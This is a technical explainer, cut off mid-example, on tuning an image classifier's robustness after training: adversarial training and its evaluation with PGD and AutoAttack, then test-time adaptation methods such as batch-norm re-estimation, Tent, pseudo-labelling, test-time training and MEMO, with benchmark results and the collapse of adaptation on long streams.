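# Adjusting a Trained Model's Robustness After Deployment: Test-Time Adaptation, Conditional Adversarial Training and Ensembling

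## What can be adjusted in a model after training

A machine-learning classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training tunes them on labelled examples until the function makes few errors, and deployment normally freezes them. This fixes the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its robustness to inputs altered by bad weather, a poor sensor or an adversary. Improving one tends to reduce the other, and the balance an operator wants can change once the model is in use. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous agent that should act more cautiously when its surroundings turn hostile. Retraining would change the balance, but it is slow and expensive. The alternative is to change something at inference, when the trained model makes predictions.

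### Shift and attack

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Inputs $x$ and labels $y$ follow one joint distribution in training (the source, $s$) and another in use (the target, $t$), so $p(x_t, y_t) \neq p(x_s, y_s)$. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) divides distribution shift into four types. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not, as when photographs of dogs become foggy but the correct label is still "dog". Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. Under conditional shift, the appearance within classes changes but the class frequencies do not. Under concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change, as when annotators adopt a new labelling convention. Most methods that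 adapt a model during use address covariate shift.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to one input, chosen to make a particular model err. The usual limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. On the common 0–255 brightness scale, $\epsilon$ is often 8, which a person can barely see. Fog does not depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker searches for the allowed change that harms a particular classifier most. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance.

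The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack models and to train them. The attacker computes how the model's loss $L$ (its numerical measure of error) responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from the original, and repeats:

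$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the pulling back, the "projection" of the name. PGD-7 takes seven such steps.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated limit. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, measured both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with $\epsilon = 8$ and a thousand steps of PGD. Per 100 images, their results come to roughly this:

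| Network | Correct on the original images | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 or 96 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 45 |

Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's own loss. The network trained this way gets 13 of the 100 images wrong before anyone attacks it, and the attack then flips another 42. It makes about nine more mistakes than the ordinary network on unattacked photographs, but under attack it still classifies 45 correctly that the ordinary network gets wrong. If all errors are equally bad, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about one input in six is attacked. An operator whose attack rate moves above and below that level from month to month has a reason to want an adjustable model.

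### How robust accuracy depends on the test

A failed attack doesn't prove that no successful one exists, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under the PGD-7 attack, and the same network scored 45.8% under PGD-20.

Much of the early literature overstated robustness because its tests were weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack gave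 a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 published models without random components, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

PGD can overestimate a model's robustness, partly because of the loss it usually maximizes. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss shrinks to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. In Croce and Hein's comparison, one CIFAR-10 model classified 79.67% of images correctly under the PGD variant that uses this loss, but 40.22% under the full set of AutoAttack attacks. Another AutoAttack component avoids this problem by using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores.

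AutoAttack is still widely used; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and relies on it. But Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, point out a limit that is important for adjustable models: AutoAttack was designed for static models, whose parameters and inputs stay fixed at inference. A defence that runs its own optimisation on each input can stop these attacks from working properly without being any harder to fool. Testing such a defence requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

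CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are the usual tests for shifts that nobody designed. Hendrycks and Dietterich made them by damaging the test images of CIFAR-10 and the validation images of ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. They used 15 types of damage, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. These corruptions are supposed to be new to the model, so the protocol discourages training on them. The original summary score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, which divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network, so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

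Adaptation papers often report accuracy only at the highest corruption severity, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does. This choice is questionable because the damage at severity 5, the highest in ImageNet-C, often hides the object, which is why *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) also notes that these artificial corruptions do not fully cover the variation found in the real world.

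Robustness to attack and robustness to corruption do not always improve together. In Balaji and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from zero to 44.84%, but average accuracy on corrupted images barely changed, at 77.99%, down from 78.35%. On ImageNet, adversarial training made robustness to corruption worse. It raised the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50, a common image network, from 76.69 to 95.48, which is close to AlexNet's error.

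### Why one training run gives one balance

Adversarial training usually minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}\right]$$

$$L_{\text{clean}} = L(f(x;\theta),y), \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)$$

The first loss is the model's error on the original image. The second is its error on the worst permitted alteration of that image, which PGD approximates again at every training step. The robustness weight $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the second loss counts. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, while $\lambda = 1$, the default in Mądry and colleagues' version, trains the model only on attacked images.

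Each training step moves the parameters in a direction that combines the clean and adversarial gradients, weighted by $\lambda$. After many thousands of steps, the parameters reach a trade-off between clean and adversarial performance specific to that value. An operator cannot adjust $\lambda$ after deployment because it appears only in the training loss, not in the deployed function $f(x;\theta)$. Training at 0.2 and again at 0.4 produces two unrelated sets of parameters, and someone who wants 0.3 must train a third. With PGD-7, each training step in every run computes seven gradients to build the attack before it computes the one that updates the network.

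There are two compatible explanations for the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Balaji and colleagues point to overlap between classes. Within $\epsilon = 8$ of one "bird" photograph in CIFAR-10, they found images that look like deer. A network that predicts "bird" across that whole neighbourhood has to misclassify any real deer inside it. Mądry and colleagues stress the network's capacity. A boundary that keeps its distance from every training image is more intricate than one that only separates the images by class, and their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every input. A larger network can help with an intricate boundary, but not with a neighbourhood that contains two classes.

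Later training methods raised robust accuracy, but it remained below clean accuracy, and each trained model still had one fixed combination of the two. A model from Mądry and colleagues classified 44.04% of images correctly under AutoAttack. In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, a CIFAR-10 model that used additional training data reached 59.53% under AutoAttack, with 89.69% clean accuracy. The most robust static model underlying the defences in Croce and colleagues' 2022 study reached 66.6% at the same $\epsilon$.

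### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain a component that is unusually easy to alter after training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training by keeping the values inside a network on a steady scale. For each feature $h$ (one channel of numbers inside the network) a batch normalisation layer computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}} + \beta$$

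where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and offset, the affine parameters. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images. At inference the layer typically uses estimates from the whole training set, which, as *Recurrent Batch Normalization* (2016) explains, makes the prediction for a given input deterministic.

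Those stored estimates become inaccurate under distribution shift. Suppose a feature had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, so that a strong response of 3 normalises to +1. In fog the contrast drops, and the same feature now has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. A strong response, again one standard deviation above the mean, is now 1.5. The stored estimates normalise it to −0.5, so the next layer receives a strong signal as a weak one. Recomputing the mean and variance from foggy images restores the +1. This requires no labels, but it does require enough images to estimate the mean and variance.

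### What can change, and who changes it

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines test-time adaptation as adapting a trained model to unlabelled test data before it makes predictions, and allows either the model or the input to change. Xiao and Snoek's survey lists five targets: the model's parameters, the inference procedure, the normalisation, the sample and the prompt. Neither survey has an obvious place for settings that a person chooses. Including those settings makes six things to adjust.

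| What changes | How it changes | What decides the change |
|---|---|---|
| The input | An optimisation or a second network cleans up the image before classification | The input itself |
| Normalisation statistics | Means and variances from test data replace the stored ones, or blend with them | Incoming data |
| A few parameters | Gradient steps on a loss that needs no labels, often on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ only | Incoming data |
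| A conditioning input | The network receives $\lambda$ alongside the image | The operator |
| The weight given to each model | An accurate model and a robust one share the decision in a chosen proportion | The operator |
| Inference compute | More optimisation steps per input, or longer reasoning in a language model | Usually the operator, through a budget |

The last column marks the most practical division among these methods. In conditional adversarial training, which includes once-for-all adversarial training, and in mixed classifiers, which combine the output probabilities of two models, a person chooses a number and the parameters don't change. While the setting is fixed, the same image gets the same answer each time, and a tester can measure clean and robust accuracy at each setting before anyone relies on it. The weakness is that someone has to know which setting suits the current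 conditions.

Such a network is "input-conditioned" in the sense that it takes $\lambda$ as an input alongside the image, $f(x,\lambda;\theta)$, and is trained on many values of $\lambda$ so that one set of parameters works for all of them. It does not infer from the image how robust to be. Balaji and colleagues' instance-adaptive adversarial training differs in that it gives each training image its own $\epsilon$, larger if the image withstands attack and smaller if it doesn't. The finished network takes only the image, so its balance between clean and robust accuracy is fixed. Both accuracies were higher than with a uniform $\epsilon$ (91.34% clean and 46.54% under attack, compared with 86.85% and 44.84%).

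In test-time adaptation, the operator chooses which parts of the model can change and how fast, but the incoming data determine the changes. Liang and colleagues separate methods that adapt to each batch independently from online methods, which carry what they have learned from one batch into the next. With an online method, the prediction for an image can depend on every image that came before it, and after a week in service the model is no longer the one that passed its tests. The advantage is that nobody has to recognise a change in conditions, such as fog, and adjust the model by hand. However, the incoming data have no labels, so the method cannot measure accuracy and has to improve a substitute. Tent, for example, increases the confidence of the model's predictions, but a model can become more confident while becoming less accurate.

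## Adapting to unlabelled test data through normalisation and entropy

The simplest kind of test-time adaptation recomputes the means and variances in the batch normalisation layers from test images and leaves every learned parameter unchanged. It has no loss function, so it needs no substitute for accuracy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, 2020) and Nado, Padhy and colleagues (*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, 2020) separately tested it on corrupted images. Nado and colleagues describe it as a change to one line of code.

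### Mixing stored and test statistics

A small batch gives a noisy estimate of a mean or a variance, so Schneider and colleagues blend the new estimate with the stored one. Write $\mu_s, \sigma_s^2$ for the stored statistics of a feature and $\mu_t, \sigma_t^2$ for its statistics on a batch of $n$ test images. The layer then uses

$$w = \frac{n}{N+n}, \qquad \bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2$$

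Here $w$ is the weight of the test batch. The operator sets it by choosing a pseudo-count $N$, which gives the stored statistics the same weight as $N$ images. Setting $N = 0$ ignores the stored statistics, as Nado and colleagues do, and a very large $N$ gives back the ordinary frozen network.

Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, but a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 on the test images. With the stored statistics, an activation of 3 normalises to $(3-0)/1 = 3$, which later layers will treat as an extreme response. With the test statistics, it normalises to $(3-2)/2 = 0.5$, which correctly places it slightly above average for the test images. An equal mix of the two sets of statistics ($N = n$) has mean 1 and variance 2.5, and gives $(3-1)/\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.26$.

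With $N$ fixed at 16 and the same test statistics, the correction grows with the number of images. A single image would move the result from 3 to 2.66, eight images to 1.65, and 64 images to 0.76.

Schneider and colleagues measured the effect of batch size on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, whose mean corruption error without adaptation is 76.7. Adapting to one image, with $N = 16$, lowered the error to 71.4. Even one image supplies many values per feature, one for each position in the feature map. Eight images lowered the error to 65.0, and all 50,000 images with the same corruption lowered it to 62.2. The full correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Without the stored statistics ($N = 0$), the network needed about eight images to match its unadapted score, and 16 to 32 to get most of the benefit. For batches smaller than 32, they recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128.

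Nado and colleagues reached 60.28 with their own ResNet-50 and batches of 100, and larger batches added little. Computing the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and freezing them for the rest reduced performance only marginally. Freezing suits an operator who doesn't want the answer for an image to depend on the other images in its batch.

A batch's mix of classes matters as well as its size, because the mean of a feature depends on which classes are present. Take a feature that responds with 4 to dogs and with 0 to everything else. If one image in ten shows a dog, the mean is 0.4 and the response to each dog is well above it. If every image shows a dog, the mean is 4, every response normalises to 0, and the signal is lost. Shuffled benchmark images rarely produce such a batch, but a camera pointed at a kennel would produce them most of the time. Mixed conditions cause a related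 problem. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, re-estimation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

The method also does little for some networks trained on very large datasets. A ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images went from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that the method worsened the performance of an EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images. They attribute this to the training set already containing many images that resemble the corrupted ones, which would make the stored statistics better than any from a small test batch.

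Batch normalisation makes a network slightly less robust but much easier to adapt. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, where lower scores are better, ResNet-50s built without it scored 72.0 and 72.4, compared with 76.7 for the batch-normalised network before adaptation and 62.2 after. They suspect that networks without batch normalisation suffer the same internal shift, but that it is spread through the learned parameters, so updating the statistics cannot correct it.

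### Tent, step by step

Correct statistics restore the scale of the features, but the learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ that follow still suit clean images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, adjust those as well. Their substitute for accuracy is the entropy of the predictions, which they minimise. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ over $C$ classes the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

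The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally probable. Lowering the entropy makes the network more confident.

Before the first batch, Tent discards the stored means and variances, marks every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as adjustable and freezes the rest of the network. These adjustable values are less than 1% of the parameters. Then, for each batch of $B$ images:

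1. The images pass forward through the network. Each normalisation layer computes its mean and variance from the current batch, and the network outputs class probabilities, which serve as its answers.
2. Tent averages the entropy of the $B$ predictions.
3. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this average with respect to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ only.
4. The optimiser takes one step that lowers the entropy.
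5. The next batch arrives, and the network processes it with the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

Each update therefore affects only the predictions for later batches, unless the operator runs a second forward pass on the current one. Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025 on ImageNet, and batches of 128 and a rate of 0.001 on the smaller datasets. They shuffled the images, which keeps the classes in each batch roughly balanced.

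Restricting the updates to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ is important because a network that can change all its parameters can reach zero entropy by giving all probability to the class that is already most probable, without learning anything about the corruption. Updating only a few parameters that act on every image in the batch makes this harder. In their tests on corrupted images, updating all the parameters never beat the unadapted network, and updating only the last layer helped at first and then did harm.

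### When more confidence means fewer errors

Two classes are enough to see how the loss works. Let $z$ be the logit, the raw score from which the network computes the probability of class A as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A positive $z$ means that A leads and a negative one that B leads. Differentiating $H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ gives

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = \frac{dH}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz} = \log\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -z\,p(1-p)$$

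Gradient descent moves $z$ in the direction opposite to the gradient, by an amount proportional to $z\,p(1-p)$. This amount has the same sign as $z$, so a positive logit rises and a negative one falls. The more probable class therefore becomes more probable even when it is wrong, because the formula doesn't use the true label.

The push is zero at $p = 0.5$, where the two classes are equally likely. It grows to a maximum at about $p = 0.82$, then shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1, so moderately confident predictions affect the update most.

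Minimising entropy on a single logit could never correct a mistake, because the sign of $z$ doesn't change. Corrections happen because images share $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Suppose four foggy photographs all show class A and have logits 2, 1.5, 1 and −0.2, so the network gets three right and the fourth narrowly wrong. Suppose also that the only adjustable parameter is an offset added to every logit. The images contribute 0.21, 0.22, 0.20 and −0.05 to the offset's update, an average of about 0.145. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the fourth logit to about −0.05, and the second raises it above zero, so the contributions from the three confident images correct the fourth prediction.

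If the fourth photograph had shown class B, the model's original answer would have been right, and the same two updates would have made it wrong. Entropy minimisation lowers error when the confident predictions are mostly right and the uncertain images have the same distortion. If the confident predictions are mostly wrong, it spreads their errors to other images, and repeated updates in one direction can make the model assign every image to a single class. This collapse is more likely on long and mixed streams.

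Wang and colleagues support the favourable case with results on CIFAR-100-C, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10-C, where predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. Changes in entropy tracked changes in loss much less closely, with a rank correlation of only 0.22 across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. They also report a clear failure, in which a network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers and Tent raised that to 79.8%. More than two thirds of the answers were wrong at the start, so there was no reliable majority to learn from.

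Even so, entropy became the standard starting point. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods for data that keep changing, calls it the foundation of most such methods, usually combined with other losses.

### Pseudo-labels

An older approach trains the network on its own predictions as if they were labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares several versions, in most cases updating only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. A teacher, an earlier copy of the network, predicts probabilities $p^t$. A student with probabilities $p^s$ learns from them, and from time to time the student replaces the teacher.

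Hard pseudo-labels keep only the teacher's top class $i$, and the loss is $-\log p^s_i$. Soft pseudo-labels keep the whole distribution, and the loss is $-\sum_c p^t_c \log p^s_c$. If the teacher and student are always the same network, the soft loss equals the entropy, but the gradients differ. When the teacher's probabilities are held fixed, the gradient of the soft loss is zero because the student already matches the teacher. Entropy minimisation also differentiates through the teacher's probabilities, and its entire gradient comes from that term.

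Rusak and colleagues' own version, robust pseudo-labelling, keeps the hard label but changes the loss to

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1 - (p^s_i)^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes the usual $-\log p^s_i$. At $q = 1$ it is $1 - p^s_i$, which tolerates wrong labels better. In the two-class case, the push on the leading logit is as follows.

| Confidence in the leading class | Entropy | Hard pseudo-label | Robust pseudo-label, $q = 1$ |
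|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ordinary hard labels affect training most when the model is nearly guessing, which is when the labels are least reliable. The usual remedy is to discard predictions below a confidence threshold. Rusak and colleagues compared the options on a ResNet-50, using four types of corruption reserved for tuning. The error was 69.5 without adaptation, 60.1 with soft labels and 53.8 with hard labels, or 51.9 when hard labels were combined with a threshold of 0.5. Robust labels lowered it to 49.7 without a threshold, and adding one raised the error slightly.

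On the main ImageNet-C corruptions, robust pseudo-labelling lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 50.5, and entropy minimisation lowered it to 51.6. On CIFAR-10-C, entropy minimisation did slightly better, lowering a large residual network's error from 26.5% to 13.3%, compared with 13.7% for robust pseudo-labelling. These differences are too small to show which loss is better in general, and Rusak and colleagues advise trying both on a new dataset.

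Their more important finding is that gradient steps on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ improved networks that re-estimated statistics could not. Large-scale training had removed these networks' need for new statistics, but robust labels still lowered the error of the ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images from 51.7 to 40.9. The error of an EfficientNet-L2 trained with 300 million extra images fell from 28.3 to 22.0, which corresponds to 17.1% of corrupted images misclassified.

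### Test-time training with a second task

Adapting with either entropy or pseudo-labels depends on the model's predictions being mostly right. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) avoid this by giving the network a second task. They rotate an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the rotation. Because they know which rotation they applied, they can measure and minimise the error on this task even for an unlabelled test image.

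The network has the shape of a Y. Shared early layers, with parameters $\theta_e$, feed two branches, one for classification ($\theta_m$) and one for rotation ($\theta_s$). Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e) + l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\,\right]$$

When a test image $x$ arrives, the method makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it, rotates them, and takes ten gradient steps on $l_s$ that change only the shared layers. The classification branch then predicts a class from the adjusted features. The standard version discards these changes before the next image, while the online version takes one step per image and keeps the result.

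Getting better at rotation helps with classification only if the two tasks want similar changes. To first order, a step of size $\eta$ on the rotation loss alters the classification loss to

$$l_m(\theta - \eta\nabla l_s) \approx l_m(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s\rangle$$

which is an improvement when the inner product of the two gradients is positive. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for smooth, convex losses. Neural networks are not convex, so they checked it on 75 corrupted test sets as well: the average inner product and the gain from the standard version had a correlation of 0.93. An operator cannot run the same check in service, because $\nabla l_m$ requires the true label.

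A second task can also be too easy. On video frames, the method raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left airplanes at 70.2%. Many airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation, and a plane in an empty sky may offer no clue about which way is up. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) similarly notes that finding the horizon is enough to predict the rotation of outdoor scenes. It replaces rotation prediction with reconstruction, hiding 75% of the test image's patches and training the network to fill them in.

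With a 26-layer residual network on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the online version's error averages 20.4% over the 15 corruptions. It did not raise the error on clean images. Training with the second task lowered that error from 8.9% to 8.1%, and single-image updates lowered it by another 0.2 points. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, test-time training cut a ResNet-18's error from 86.6% to 66.3%. For the same architecture, Rusak and colleagues used robust pseudo-labels to cut the error from 85.4% to 61.9%. Test-time training requires the rotation branch from the start, so an operator who receives a finished classifier cannot add the method without retraining the network.

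### One image at a time

Tent needs a batch, and test-time training needs a special network. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, set out to do without both. Their method takes one image, makes $B$ altered copies with random combinations of simple image operations, and averages the network's predictions over the copies:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x_i), \qquad \ell(\theta; x) = H(\bar p)$$

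It takes one gradient step on $\ell$, which may change every parameter in the network, and then classifies the original image. It restores the original parameters before adapting to the next image.

MEMO averages the predictions for several copies of an image before computing the entropy, and the order matters. If the network calls one copy of a photograph a dog with 99% confidence and another a cat with 99% confidence, the average of the two entropies is only 0.056, so a loss that averaged entropies would already be close to its minimum. The average prediction, however, is half dog and half cat, with an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two classes. MEMO's loss is therefore low only when the copies agree and the network is confident. This also allows MEMO to correct a prediction using a single image. If the network narrowly favours the wrong class for the original but the right one for most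 of the copies, the update moves its prediction towards the right class.

On ImageNet-C, MEMO lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.9. Most of that gain came from single-image normalisation statistics, which Zhang and colleagues apply by default and which give 71.4 on their own. The gradient step contributed more with a small robust vision transformer, where MEMO lowered the error from 49.4 to 40.6, compared with 48.0 for the statistics alone and 46.8 for Tent using batches of 64. On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO lowered a 26-layer residual network's error from 22.5% to 19.6%, but averaging the predictions over the copies, without updating the model, already gave 19.9%.

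Repeated updates with this loss are unsafe. When Zhang and colleagues carried the changes over from image to image in preliminary tests, the network tended to end up predicting the same label every time with complete confidence.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) applies the same objective to vision-language models such as CLIP. These models classify an image by comparing its numerical representation with those of short texts, one per class, such as "a photo of a dog". TPT keeps the image and text networks fixed and treats the words before the class name as adjustable vectors. For each test image, it makes many altered copies, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and takes a gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction. It then classifies the image with the new prompt and restores the original prompt before the next image. A prompt contains far fewer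 numbers than the model, and a bad update can change only the representations of the class descriptions. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) proposes new forms of the entropy loss and evaluates them on prompt tuning with ImageNet and four of its variants.

### The gains, then and now

A ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C allows the closest comparison between methods. Scores are mean corruption errors, so lower is better.

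| Method | Test images used at a time | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 76.7 | Schneider and colleagues |
| Re-estimated statistics | 1 | 71.4 | Schneider and colleagues |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Tent, reset after every batch | 64 | 64.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Re-estimated statistics | 256 | 61.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Tent, changes kept | 64 | 54.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
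| Entropy minimisation, tuned | Batches, over a few passes | 51.6 | Rusak and colleagues |
| Robust pseudo-labels, tuned | Batches, over a few passes | 50.5 | Rusak and colleagues |

The two Tent rows differ by ten points, and their methods differ only in whether changes to the model carry over from one batch to the next. A single entropy step does little. Tent outperforms new normalisation statistics alone because it accumulates hundreds of small steps in a consistent direction, but this accumulation also harms the model when the direction is bad.

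Wang and colleagues reported plain error rather than the AlexNet-relative score. With a ResNet-50 and batches of 64, error was 49.9% with new normalisation statistics and 44.0% with Tent, compared with 47.4% for the best specially trained network in their comparison. Based on Schneider and colleagues' accuracy figure, a ResNet-50 without adaptation has an error of about 61%, so the new statistics account for roughly two thirds of Tent's improvement.

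Their share is larger still on CIFAR-10-C, both in the original results and in a recent replication. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, reran both methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. These are the accuracies at the highest severity.

| Experiment | Unadapted | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020: 26-layer residual network, batches of 128 | 59.2% | 82.7% | 85.7% |
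| Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026: WideResNet-28-10, batches of 200 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

New normalisation statistics accounted for 89% of Tent's gain in the 2020 experiment and 93% in the 2026 one. Tent's extra contribution was smaller in 2026, probably in part because the 2020 run adapted to the whole test set before making its final predictions, while the 2026 run predicted each batch as it arrived. Averaged over all severities, Tent reduced the 2026 error from 26.5% without adaptation to 13.3%. Both numbers match those Rusak and colleagues published for entropy minimisation on a network of the same design.

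Although accuracy rose on average, Tent lowered it in 6 of the 75 conditions and new statistics lowered it in 7. Nearly all of these were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.14 points for Tent and 0.79 for new statistics at the mildest brightness level. On the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. An operator who expects mostly clean images with occasional bad weather has to weigh a small loss on most images against a much larger gain on a few.

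Batch size affected the two methods differently. On six corruptions at two severities, accuracy with new statistics rose from 82.3% with batches of 32 to 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512. Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1% and then fell to 84.8%. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest this may be because larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates for the same number of images, though they did not vary the two separately.

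They also tested EATA, a variant of Tent that learns only from predictions that are confident and unlike those it has already used. Its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by 0.09 points on average, and they conclude that filtering can leave an adaptation method practically inactive. Their settings make this almost inevitable. The filter discards any prediction whose cosine similarity to the running average of earlier ones exceeds 0.05. With ten balanced classes that average is nearly uniform, and any set of ten probabilities has a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ to the uniform distribution, so the filter rejects almost everything after the first updates. With a thousand classes the same bound is 0.03, and a threshold of 0.05 leaves some predictions to learn from. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-C, EATA was clearly active, scoring 51.2 against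 the 53.5 they list for Tent (lower is better).

Newer architectures change which parameters are worth adjusting. Vision transformers typically normalise each image separately, so they have no stored batch statistics to replace, and adaptation must rely on gradient steps. Rusak and colleagues adapted a small transformer with a form of soft pseudo-labelling and found that the more of the network they updated, the better it did. The mean corruption error fell from 62.3 to 51.8 when they changed only the affine layers, and to 43.5 when they changed all the weights, which had never helped Tent on residual networks. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* continues the work on transformers, starting from an unadapted ViT-B/16 that averages only 38.8% accuracy over the 15 corruptions. It replaces the entropy loss in Tent, EATA and other existing methods and leaves the rest of each method unchanged.

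## Why test-time adaptation fails on long or mixed data streams

On a long enough stream, the small updates Tent makes on each batch accumulate and usually ruin the model's accuracy. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on streams of 7.5 million corrupted images. On the easiest stream, a ResNet-50 classified 34.1% of the images correctly without adaptation, but only 3.9% with Tent. They say a model has "collapsed" once its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation.

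*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* distinguishes two processes that cause this failure. In error accumulation, the model learns from its own mistakes and so makes more of them. In catastrophic forgetting, the updates overwrite what the model learned from labelled data, including abilities that its developers checked before deployment.

### Collapse, one update at a time

In this example, a model separates two classes and adds a single adjustable offset $b$ to every logit. As before, a positive logit $z$ means class A and a negative one means class B. Every batch contains two foggy photographs of class A, with logits 2 and 1.5, and two of class B, with logits −1 and −0.5. The model initially classifies all four correctly but is less confident about the B photographs. Each entropy step adds the step size times the batch average of $z\,p(1-p)$ to $b$. With an unrealistically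 large step size of 5, the whole process takes five updates.

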